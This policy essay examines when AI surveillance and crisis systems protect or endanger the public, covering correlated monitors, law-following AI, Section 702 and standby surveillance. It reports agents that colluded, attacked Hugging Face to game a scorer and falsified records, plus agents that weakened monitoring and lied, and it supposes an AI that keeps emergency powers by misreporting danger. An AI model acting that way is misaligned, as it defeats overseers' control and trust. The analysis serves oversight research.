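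This looks more like a careless way to finish a task than an attempt to mislead detectives. The police's spam filter caught the tip, so no investigator saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police on 7 October. A false tip written to get past the filter could have wasted weeks of police time before the developer found out. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

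### Emergency powers that don't end

During an outbreak, a government might let an AI close stations, block orders for DNA and redirect ambulances without human approval. Officials would expect to take these powers back once infections fell. A misaligned AI might try to keep them because they help it pursue its goal, even if that goal is as ordinary as keeping next year's infection figures low. If the same system also measured the danger, it could keep its powers without openly defying anyone, by continuing to report that it was too early to end the emergency measures.

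Powers can also outlast a crisis by mistake, for example when a technician forgets to cancel the AI's access. Anyone who notices can then cancel it, and the system won't resist. A president might also misuse an emergency by extending it to avoid an election, though voters could at least see who benefited. Powers that expire on a fixed date unless people renew them would help in all these cases, especially if somebody other than the AI decides whether the danger has passed. But the AI might still persuade people to renew them.

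OpenAI can now stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a statement the company made in November 2026. Thirty-five seconds would be fast enough in almost any crisis, if somebody knew the order was necessary and was willing to give it.

An operator's willingness to shut down an AI it distrusts depends on what else would stop working. After one incident in September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. An outbreak that doubles every four days would grow nearly sevenfold in that time. A health ministry that relied on an AI for contact tracing might therefore leave the AI running despite serious doubts, unless the ministry still had enough staff to do the work by hand.

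### Three monitors and one blind spot

A government could use several AIs to check one another. If three independent monitors each miss one threat in 20, only one threat in 8,000 will get past all three (20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000). But if the monitors are copies of one model looking at the same data, close to one in 20 may get past all three, because whatever hides a threat from one copy will usually hide it from the others.

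Most real arrangements would fall between these extremes. In the table, each monitor still misses 5 per cent of threats. Some of those misses come from a blind spot that all three monitors share, and the rest are independent.

| Share of a monitor's misses due to the common blind spot | Threats that all three miss | Number missed out of 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.0125% | about 1 |
| 1% | 0.06% | 6 |
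| 10% | 0.51% | 51 |
| 50% | 2.5% | 250 |
| All | 5% | 500 |

If three monitors each miss 5 per cent of threats, and only a tenth of those misses come from a blind spot they all share, together they miss about 40 times as many threats as three independent monitors would. Adding monitors hardly helps, because even a hundred with the same blind spot would miss about 0.5 per cent of threats.

Identical monitors can also let more false alarms through than independent ones. Suppose a missile warning reaches the president only if two of three monitors confirm it, and each confirms 5 per cent of false alarms. Independent monitors would pass on about 0.7 per cent of them, but identical ones would pass on about 5 per cent.

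Buying the monitors from different companies should help, though perhaps less than hoped. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. The questions weren't about pathogens or missiles, so the 60 per cent figure can't be used in the table. But the result is a good reason not to assume that different companies' monitors will make mistakes independently.

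The calculation also assumes that the monitors don't cooperate. Misaligned monitors might, if they could communicate.

### What developers' own agents did in 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later sent three investigators to work at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

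The agents expected the scorer to read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, so they looked for ways to falsify those records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale. OpenAI hadn't set the scorer to read the records.

The agents' cooperation is the most worrying part for anyone who hopes to use one AI to watch another. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few behaved better. A forum discussion of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, quotes the reasoning of one agent that judged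 the activity malicious and refused to take part. But a government that relied on three monitors to report one another would need refusal to be much more common.

The investigators also had to use an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to search more than a thousand very long transcripts, and it overlooked some of the tampering. OpenAI had used the same model for some of the agents in the hacking test. Wijk and colleagues think it missed things mostly because the tampering was complex, and nothing suggests that it was protecting other copies of itself. But someone who saw only the search results could not have told whether the model had made mistakes or was protecting its copies.

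Other developers and testers found similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. According to KRDO, most of those cases involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the institute knew of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's models were deliberately run without their cyber safeguards in both sets of tests. The results therefore don't show how often a model with its safeguards on would do the same.

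Agents have also caused smaller surprises during more routine work. SecurityWeek describes two internal incidents in which agents took ordinary coding instructions as permission to weaken monitoring, and one of the agents gave a false answer about it. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes OpenAI's tentative explanation that the behaviour might come from safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

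Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The security company Manifold has counted 59 publicly reported cases across the industry between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that companies took a median of 70 days to disclose them, and fully disclosed the root cause in only 24 per cent. Without knowing the cause, a ministry that uses the same model can't tell whether to worry about an error, an intruder or the model's aims.

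### Cheating on a test and seizing power

The 2026 cases are good evidence that capable agents sometimes exceed their authority, cooperate in doing so and falsify records, but much weaker evidence that any agent wants lasting power. In the transcripts from July, whenever agents reasoned about tampering with records, they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. They joined the attack because they thought it would help the group cheat and because they were inclined to help other agents.

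Some of the agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's systems because it helped them cheat. Bostrom warned about this kind of resource-gathering, though the agents did it only for a test score. An agent inside a warning system could do a lot of damage in the same way without any plan to take power.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes the July incident as a "significant loss of control". A United Nations panel on AI defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition Russell has a reasonable case, because OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The company did regain control, but people might not be able to do so if an AI were trying to prevent it.

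It remains unknown whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The METR investigation didn't cover this, but The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists it among the questions METR wants independent investigations to answer. OpenAI has since given Apollo Research, the organisation behind *The Loss of Control Playbook*, access to study whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months testing claims, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

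*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that the company's models from summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR reviewed the report, but the assessment predates the 2026 incidents and covers much weaker models.

### From vulnerability to loss of control

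Stix and colleagues think that society will eventually face a loss of control if present trends continue. Their argument has five steps:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. Competition and the prospect of profit will lead people to give them more access and more important jobs.
3. Society will then reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could obtain, everything it needs to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong.
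4. Something will go wrong, either through misalignment or through a "pure malfunction", an ordinary fault with no aim behind it.
5. A loss of control will therefore follow sooner or later, unless safeguards can hold it off indefinitely.

The conclusion is less extreme than it sounds, because Stix and colleagues count two different outcomes as loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, possibly at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They call anything milder than either a "deviation", which is probably the right word for the Hugging Face attack. They give no probabilities, and they noted in 2025 that experts considered then-current AI incapable of causing a loss of control.

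The claim about growing capability has held up well since then. The claim about pressure is plausible for crisis systems, because a government that fears a faster rival has a strong reason to automate. But pressure can also lead institutions to restrict AI. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that several American banks restricted their AI agents after the Hugging Face attack, even though no bank had suffered a similar incident. The banks may loosen these restrictions once the scare fades.

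Something will almost certainly go wrong, but most faults are harmless. Stix and colleagues give the example of some older models that explained the word "distribute" when users asked what a certain strange string of characters meant. A fault like this usually makes a system less capable, so it is unlikely to help the system evade control. Misalignment is more dangerous because it can leave all the AI's abilities intact. In missile warning, however, a single ordinary fault could start a war before anyone corrected it.

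The step from a fault to a loss of control is the weakest in the argument, because the definition of a state of vulnerability already contains much of the conclusion. If an AI has everything it needs to cause a disaster except a fault, then a fault will cause one. The argument can't establish how many real systems are in that state, or what share of faults would be serious enough to cause a disaster.

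Whether a loss of control eventually happens also depends on whether safeguards improve. If the chance stayed at 1 per cent a year, the total would reach about 63 per cent over a century and approach certainty after that. If the yearly chance started at 1 per cent and halved every ten years, the total would never exceed about 14 per cent. Stix and colleagues recognise that strong safeguards might suspend the danger, but they add that every new model or new use changes the risk, which is a good reason to doubt that the chance will fall so steadily.

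### Keeping systems small and apart

If the danger comes mainly from one AI that senses, judges and acts, a government can avoid much of it by not building one. Software in a sewage laboratory could be allowed only to add alerts to a list. A separate organisation could compare the list with hospital records, and people could decide whether to close the stations. A misaligned AI in the laboratory might still hide a virus, but it couldn't stop patients from going to hospital or doctors from noticing that they were ill. If the software failed to report 5 per cent of outbreaks and the hospitals independently overlooked 20 per cent, only 1 per cent would go undetected.

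Stix and colleagues recommend something similar for the near future. They would give each AI only the access its task requires and reject direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits. The banks already do some of this. They limit how long agents can work, block their access to passwords and records, and prepare to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down. Turchin's narrow AI police would also fit this approach better than Goertzel's Nanny, at least if the police software couldn't order arrests.

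This approach is convincing for slow hazards such as epidemics, where people have days to compare different kinds of evidence. It is harder to use for missile warning, because each handover between separate systems uses up some of the half hour before impact. Limited systems are also less useful. An AI that can't see hospital records won't detect that a faint signal in the sewage matches three odd cases of pneumonia.

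Keeping systems separate can fail too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI has since concluded that isolated test environments alone can't contain highly capable models. Ten agencies might run separate systems and discover only after a disaster that all of them used the same underlying model. Emergencies also create pressure to connect systems. An official might connect two of them during an outbreak to save a day's work, then leave them connected afterwards. If this kept happening, the government would gradually end up with the single system it had decided not to build.

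## The conditions that decide which outcome occurs

An official who connects two AI systems during an outbreak may save lives that week and leave behind something dangerous, although nobody has changed a line of the software. Much of the difference between protection and threat lies in the arrangements around a system. Six questions about those arrangements apply to any proposal:

1. Whom does the AI obey?
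2. Does it watch hazards or people?
3. Who can inspect it and stop it?
4. Can rivals see that it is defensive?
5. Will the protection arrive before the danger?
6. Can people dismantle it?

One unfavorable condition can outweigh several favorable ones. An AI system that tracks only submarines, is controlled by an elected government and has records open to parliament could still lead to war if a rival expects a disarming attack.

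### Whom does the AI obey?

At one point during the attempted coup of August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom mentions in a footnote. An AI that obeyed whoever had the right credentials would have obeyed the plotters. An AI that obeys a procedure, such as the agreement of several people who don't answer to one another, is safer.

Suppose a surveillance system needs permission from five keyholders before it will search for a named person. Each has an independent 10 per cent chance of going along with an abuse, and a 5 per cent chance of being unreachable in an emergency. If all five must agree, an abuse succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, but about 23 per cent of genuine emergency requests fail. If any three are enough, about 0.1 per cent of emergency requests fail, but about 0.9 per cent of attempted abuses succeed. These figures depend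 on the keyholders acting independently, so they don't hold if one president appoints all five.

Nielsen thinks people worry too much about who controls a superintelligence and too little about how much power it gives its user or itself. He is right that a good procedure makes abuse less likely but no less harmful. So the people proposing a system should be able to name the party it obeys and show that no single person can replace that party. They should also let outsiders test what the AI does when a head of government gives an order outside the procedure.

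The company that trains a model also has some say. OpenAI enforced its rules when it banned the user who wanted help tracking Uyghurs' travel, but it is much harder for a company to refuse its own government. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and that its contract talks with Anthropic broke down over the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the company's designation as a supply-chain risk threatened a contract worth up to $200 million.

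The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have ruled differently on each. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation under one law was illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's exclusion under the other law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why".

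Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*.

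The Pentagon reasonably argues that voters didn't elect Anthropic. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the company in court, partly agrees. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he objects to a system in which a few powerful people decide in private contract talks how exposed the public is to surveillance, and he wants Congress to legislate. Until it does, company limits can delay a government, but they bind only the companies that adopt them.

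### Should an AI refuse unlawful orders?

Armies already expect soldiers to refuse some orders. In 1956 Israeli border police at Kafr Qasim followed an order to shoot people who broke a curfew, and killed nearly 50 Arab villagers who hadn't heard about it. Officers in neighbouring villages received the same order that evening but let people go home. The military court that tried the killers held that soldiers must disobey an order so plainly illegal that a black flag seems to fly above it.

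An AI could follow a similar rule. In 2025 the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break the law even when users tell them to. They thought this was especially important for agents that do government work.

Surveillance orders are seldom obviously illegal, though. In a ruling made public in January 2025, a federal judge in New York held that the FBI should have obtained a warrant before searching its foreign intelligence databases for a US resident's messages. The special court that supervises those databases has continued to approve rules that don't require one. An AI told to run such a search without a warrant could find a respectable legal opinion for either complying or refusing.

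Somebody therefore has to decide what counts as unlawful. If the developer decides, a private company has a veto over the government. If the government's own lawyers decide, the executive approves its own orders. Courts are more independent but may take months. If the AI decides, it acts as a judge without having been appointed, and a misaligned AI could refuse any order by calling it unlawful.

Mistaken refusals would also be common. Suppose an army's AI receives a million orders a year, 100 of them unlawful. If it refuses 99 per cent of the unlawful orders and one in 1,000 of the lawful ones, it makes 99 justified refusals and about 1,000 mistaken ones. Officers would soon demand an override, which anyone planning a coup would use.

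The D.C. Circuit has already treated an AI model's refusals as a danger. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government's evidence against Anthropic included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths, and the court found this fear reasonable. Under that ruling, training a model to refuse may be grounds for excluding it from military work.

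A short list of forbidden orders seems more workable than a general duty to obey the law. A legislature could specify a few orders that no government AI may carry out, such as firing on an unarmed crowd or locking members of parliament out of their building. Courts would rule on everything else. The AI would decline a listed order and record it, but would not resist its operators or act against them, because the power to do so would be dangerous if the AI was mistaken or misaligned. A ruling party could still shorten the list, but it would have to do so in public before giving the order.

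### Does it watch hazards or people?

Moscow's metro introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system, to let passengers pay with their faces. By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, according to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), a comparison of six AI systems in six countries. People who had protested before also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any new protest.

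The police did this with their existing cameras by changing the list of faces. A sensor that detects viruses or measures a data centre's electricity use can't identify a demonstrator, even if its owner wants it to, so physical limits are more reliable than promises about how officials will use the data.

Some hazards, such as the bomb made of glass, metal and a battery, can be detected only by watching what people do. Even a sewage alarm may lead to an investigation of individuals. A hazard monitor can still pass this test if identifying anyone requires a separate step that uses separate equipment and that someone outside the agency must approve for a stated case.

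The European Union's AI Act puts part of this distinction into law. Since February 2025 it has banned several ways of using AI on people, including:

- collecting face images indiscriminately from the internet or camera footage to build recognition databases
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- inferring people's politics, religion or sexual orientation from their biometric data
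- scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified or unrelated penalties

Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime. They normally need prior approval from a court or another independent authority.

The limits on recorded footage are weaker. If police film a march on Saturday and search the footage for faces on Monday, the Act treats the software as high-risk instead of banning it, and the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The Act also bans predicting crime only when the prediction is based solely on profiling, so software that adds some evidence about a person's actions falls outside the ban.

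The Act's largest gap is its deliberate exemption for AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Member states wanted to keep control of those matters. A government that described a protest movement as a threat to national security could try to claim this exemption for its surveillance. Human rights law would still apply, and European courts need not accept the government's description, but they might not rule until years after the arrests. Russia's exemptions are broader. Sania and colleagues note that its 2022 law on biometric data exempts ordinary law enforcement as well as the intelligence services.

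### Who can inspect it and stop it?

Inspectors need complete records, time to read them and the power to switch a system off. Police must enter a reason when they search Flock's number-plate network, but the reasons are often so vague that an audit is useless, according to investigations cited by Sania and colleagues. They also describe Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used to identify targets in Gaza. Investigative reports found that analysts spent about 20 seconds checking each target, mainly to confirm that he was male.

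The American dispute over Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is largely about inspection. This law let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. An American's messages to those foreigners could end up in the same databases, which the FBI could search for her name without a warrant.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress that more than 99 per cent of the bureau's searches followed the rules. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, which argues for reform, cites press reports of a secret court ruling. The court reportedly criticised the government for using filters to bring up Americans' messages without logging this as a search. If so, Patel's percentage left out the searches that most needed checking. The ruling is still secret,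 so outsiders can't tell how many searches went unlogged.

Congress has not agreed on a remedy. In April 2026 the House voted 235 to 191 to extend Section 702 with monthly reviews of the FBI's searches for information about Americans, approval by FBI lawyers and criminal penalties for deliberate violations, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. In June a Senate motion to take up the bill failed, 47 to 52. Critics want a judge to approve these searches, but supporters of the programme have long replied that applying for a warrant takes too long when an attack may be close. Requiring a warrant except in emergencies, and reviewing emergency searches within days, would meet much of that concern.

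AI makes the dispute more urgent because software can now read messages that no analyst would have had time to open. More than two dozen advocacy groups made a similar point in a November letter, which Common Dreams describes in *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. The political balance is also about to change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised more oversight of surveillance and AI companies.

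The power to stop a system is separate from the power to inspect it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that would require military AI systems to let people intervene, return to manual control and see records of how the systems chose their targets. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to aim one. The office that would test these systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The bill's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' proposals.

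An agency could test whether inspection works by having an outside body secretly run some improper searches and counting how many the inspectors catch. If they catch three out of 50, the agency's compliance rate deserves little confidence, even if it is close to 100 per cent.

### Letting everybody look

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the American scientist and novelist David Brin imagined two cities full of cameras. In one, only the police can see the pictures. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including those in the police station. Brin expected cameras to spread whatever the law said, so he thought the important choice was who could see the pictures. He proposed giving everyone access, an arrangement often called reciprocal transparency.

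A case from Minneapolis supports him. In May 2020 the police first described George Floyd's death as a medical incident during an arrest. Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed an officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and her video helped convict the officer of murder.

The security expert Bruce Schneier replied to Brin in 2008 that sharing information equally doesn't help much when people start with unequal power. Even if you and a police officer can read each other's files, she can still arrest you. AI widens the gap, since an agency can use it to analyse footage from every camera in the city while a citizen looks through one. Open cameras would also be very useful to stalkers.

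Citizens could instead monitor how officials use the system without seeing the footage. Estonia lets residents look up which public bodies have viewed their personal data. This covers much of the data the state holds about them, with exceptions for matters such as criminal investigations. A camera network could similarly notify people, perhaps a year later, that someone had searched for them and why. This would keep the best part of Brin's idea, public scrutiny of the powerful, without exposing everyone else.

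### Can rivals see that it is defensive?

The monitoring network for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty uses more than 300 stations and laboratories around the world to detect explosions and test the air for radioactive traces. It detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests. All member states can receive the data, so none gains an advantage over the others, and the network's seismometers can't be used to guide missiles. The network operates even though the treaty has never entered into force.

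Few surveillance systems reassure a rival, because software that counts missile silos in satellite images can also help someone aim at them, and an overnight update can change what the software looks for. A frightened rival therefore has little reason to trust the owner's promises. The rival's own experts would have to conclude, from evidence they can check themselves, that the system would be of little use in a first strike even if its owner wanted to launch one.

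Limits on hardware and location are better evidence than limits on software. Underwater microphones fixed near a country's own ports can warn of approaching submarines, but they can't track a rival's fleet across an ocean. The owner would have to accept less coverage than it could otherwise have. A navy that needs to protect merchant ships in mid-ocean may reasonably refuse, and in that case better inspection won't remove the rival's fear.

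### Will the protection arrive before the danger?

The same inventions can be safe or deadly depending on the order in which they arrive. Nielsen gives the example of an effective missile shield, which would have a very different effect if it came before several countries had large numbers of intercontinental missiles than if it came after. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development, Bostrom's name for speeding up protective inventions and slowing down dangerous ones. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued for a similar policy under the name "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive or decentralised.

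Defensive technology can make surveillance less necessary. Each person infected with the virus described earlier would pass it to 2.5 others, so the government would have to prevent more than 60 per cent of infections to make the outbreak shrink. If cleaner indoor air halved transmission, the government would have to prevent only a little over 20 per cent of the remaining infections. It may be able to do that with voluntary testing and without tracing everybody's movements, and air filters would work the same way under any later government.

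Some defensive technology helps attackers too. A country that had secretly vaccinated its own population could release a virus with much less fear of the consequences. Vaccines and filters that everyone can buy don't create this advantage, which is a good reason to share them.

Money is another obstacle, because people rarely pay for protection against a disease that doesn't exist yet. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the American government agreed to buy vaccine doses before the trials had finished, so companies could build production lines early. Governments could make similar commitments to buy air filters and masks before a pandemic begins.

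To be early enough, a defence must be in use in places such as schools, and not only working in a laboratory, before small groups can make the weapon. There may be no defence to install against a weapon made from household materials, and the choice is then between accepting the risk and preparing to monitor people.

### Keeping surveillance on standby

Bostrom's compromise is to build the cameras, networks and response teams in advance but hardly use them until a dangerous discovery appears, because he worries that the police might then have only days to react. He admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a ruler need only switch on a surveillance system that already exists.

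The writer Julian Sanchez, whom Bostrom quotes, imagines compulsory cameras in every home that police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might obey that rule for many years. But the cameras would still be there when someone with less respect for the law came to power, and they would be hard to remove.

The Netherlands had an unusually thorough population register before Germany invaded in 1940. It recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the country's Jews did not survive, a much higher share than in Belgium or France, and historians consider the register one of several reasons. In March 1943 resistance members attacked the Amsterdam registry with explosives but destroyed only about 15 per cent of its records.

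A rough calculation shows when standby might still be worthwhile. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe that universal surveillance could address is 0.1 per cent, and a system on standby would prevent half of these catastrophes. The system would then lower the yearly risk by 0.05 percentage points. If a ruler seizing the system would be as bad as the catastrophe, the yearly chance of a seizure has to be below one in 2,000, or an average of less than one seizure every 2,000 years. For comparison, the American constitution, one of the oldest still in force, has lasted less than 240 years. If a seizure would be only a tenth as bad, perhaps because people could eventually overthrow the ruler, the limit is one in 200. If the yearly chance of catastrophe were 2 per cent, the two limits would rise to one in 100 and one in ten.

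So the case for standby depends on strong evidence that the danger is large and close, and a government that builds the system early lacks that evidence. Bostrom suggests using structured transparency to reduce the risk of seizure, with several independent parties approving each use. This would help as long as the parties stayed independent, but an occupying army or a successful coup could replace them all.

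A surveillance system kept on standby might also fail when needed, for example after 20 years switched off. Officials can't know that its software will recognise dangerous behaviour unless they test it regularly on real people, and response teams lose their skills if they never respond. To keep the system ready to work within hours, officials would therefore have to watch people fairly often.

Keeping the capacity to respond on standby is much safer. Governments can maintain spare vaccine factories, trained contact tracers and stocks of masks for years, and a dictator who inherited them would gain very little.

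### Can people dismantle it?

Section 702 shows that surveillance can continue after the law authorising it expires. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that the law lapsed on 12 June 2026, but collection continued under a one-year certification that the surveillance court had approved in March. Companies still have to hand over the data, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this can continue until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the amount collected, although he worried that companies might stop complying. The continued collection is lawful, and ending it gradually gives Congress time to decide.

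Of the six systems that Sania and colleagues studied, the authorities have formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam designed to detect welfare fraud. Audits had found it biased. The city had one clear owner for the system, ran a pilot before relying on it and published the results, all of which made it easier to stop. Lavender may also be out of use, but nobody has confirmed this.

Flock's camera network is harder to remove because it has thousands of owners. Its cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities, and some belong to businesses and homeowners' associations. In 2025 Evanston, Illinois, ended its contract over concerns about who could see the data. The company took down most of the cameras, then reinstalled them without permission, and the city had to demand their removal again. After a city removes its cameras, its residents still pass those of neighbouring towns.

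A protective system that is easy to dismantle may also be gone when it is needed. American politicians have cut funding for sewage monitoring by more than half without much public protest, and a virus could arrive the year after a city closes its laboratory. Dangerous powers should therefore expire unless renewed, while harmless protection should be funded for many years at a time. An agency can show that it could manage without a surveillance system by switching it off for a week each year and proving to outsiders that it has deleted old data on schedule.

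### Applying the questions to three systems

The table gives the likely answers for a network that samples sewage at treatment plants, a citywide AI police camera system, and a global AI overseer like Goertzel's Nanny.

| Question | Wastewater network | City cameras with AI | Global AI overseer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whom does it obey? | A health department | The police, within limits set by a supplier | Its programmed goals |
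| Hazards or people? | Hazards | People | Both |
| Who can inspect and stop it? | Other laboratories and elected officials | A council or court, if the logs are complete | Possibly nobody |
| Can rivals see that it is defensive? | Yes, if it shares its data | Mostly irrelevant | No, since it would have to overrule them |
| Does protection come in time? | Often, for slow epidemics | Sometimes for known suspects, rarely for unknown plotters | Only if people can build a safe one first |
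| Can people dismantle it? | Very easily | With difficulty | Probably not |

A wastewater network can monitor disease without singling out small groups as long as each sample comes from a large population. A law could forbid samples from fewer than, say, 10,000 people except during a declared outbreak. Without such a rule, a health department could move its samplers to the drains of particular apartment blocks and monitor the residents.

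City cameras can be acceptable or alarming depending on which records are kept. New Hampshire requires police to delete number-plate scans within three minutes unless the plate matches one they are looking for. Police can still stop a stolen car, but they can't look up a month later who drove to a political meeting. The rule makes the cameras less useful for solving crimes, because detectives often learn which car matters only days later. Police also still control the list of wanted plates, so someone outside the force should check whose plates are on it.

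No rule of this kind would work on the global overseer, because the overseer could ignore it. A less ambitious international agency might do better. It could use AI to monitor only large computing sites and DNA suppliers, publish its methods, and leave enforcement to governments. Several states would share control of the agency, and each could withdraw. This would give up most of the protection Goertzel wanted, including any defence against weapons made from ordinary materials, but a mistake by the agency would be much easier to survive.

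### Where the conditions conflict

Secrecy is the hardest conflict, because intelligence agencies have good reasons for it. If they reveal how they learned of a plot, they may expose an informant, and the next plotter will avoid the same mistake. But the same secrecy can conceal an illegal search. Inspectors with security clearance can see more than the public, but the public may not learn what they find. The surveillance court that criticised the unlogged searches had clearance, and voters learned of its criticism only through the press.

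Different facts need different amounts of secrecy. Somebody planning an attack would find a list of the purchases that trigger an alarm very useful, but would have almost no use for the number of people the alarm flagged last year and how many of them police arrested, charged or cleared. Agencies could publish those totals every year, show individual cases to inspectors at once, and release court rulings with informants' names removed. A few totals might still reveal too much, for example if an agency had only one informant in a small group. A judge could then delay publication for a fixed time.

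Openness towards citizens can also worsen relations with rivals. If a parliament publishes how well its navy tracks submarines, voters can judge whether the programme is worth the money, but a rival learns that its own submarines are in danger. If the programme stays secret, the rival has to guess and may overestimate the danger. Neither openness nor secrecy reassures a state about sensors that threaten its ability to retaliate, so the useful decision is how many to build.

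Almost every check, such as a keyholder's approval, a warrant or a second opinion, slows the response. Health ministries can usually wait, but missile-warning crews can't. Governments could let AI act immediately when its action is easy to reverse, such as holding a DNA order for a day, and require several people's consent when the action is hard to reverse. Neither rule works for a launch order, which is both urgent and irreversible. The safest way to gain time there is still to have weapons that can survive an attack.
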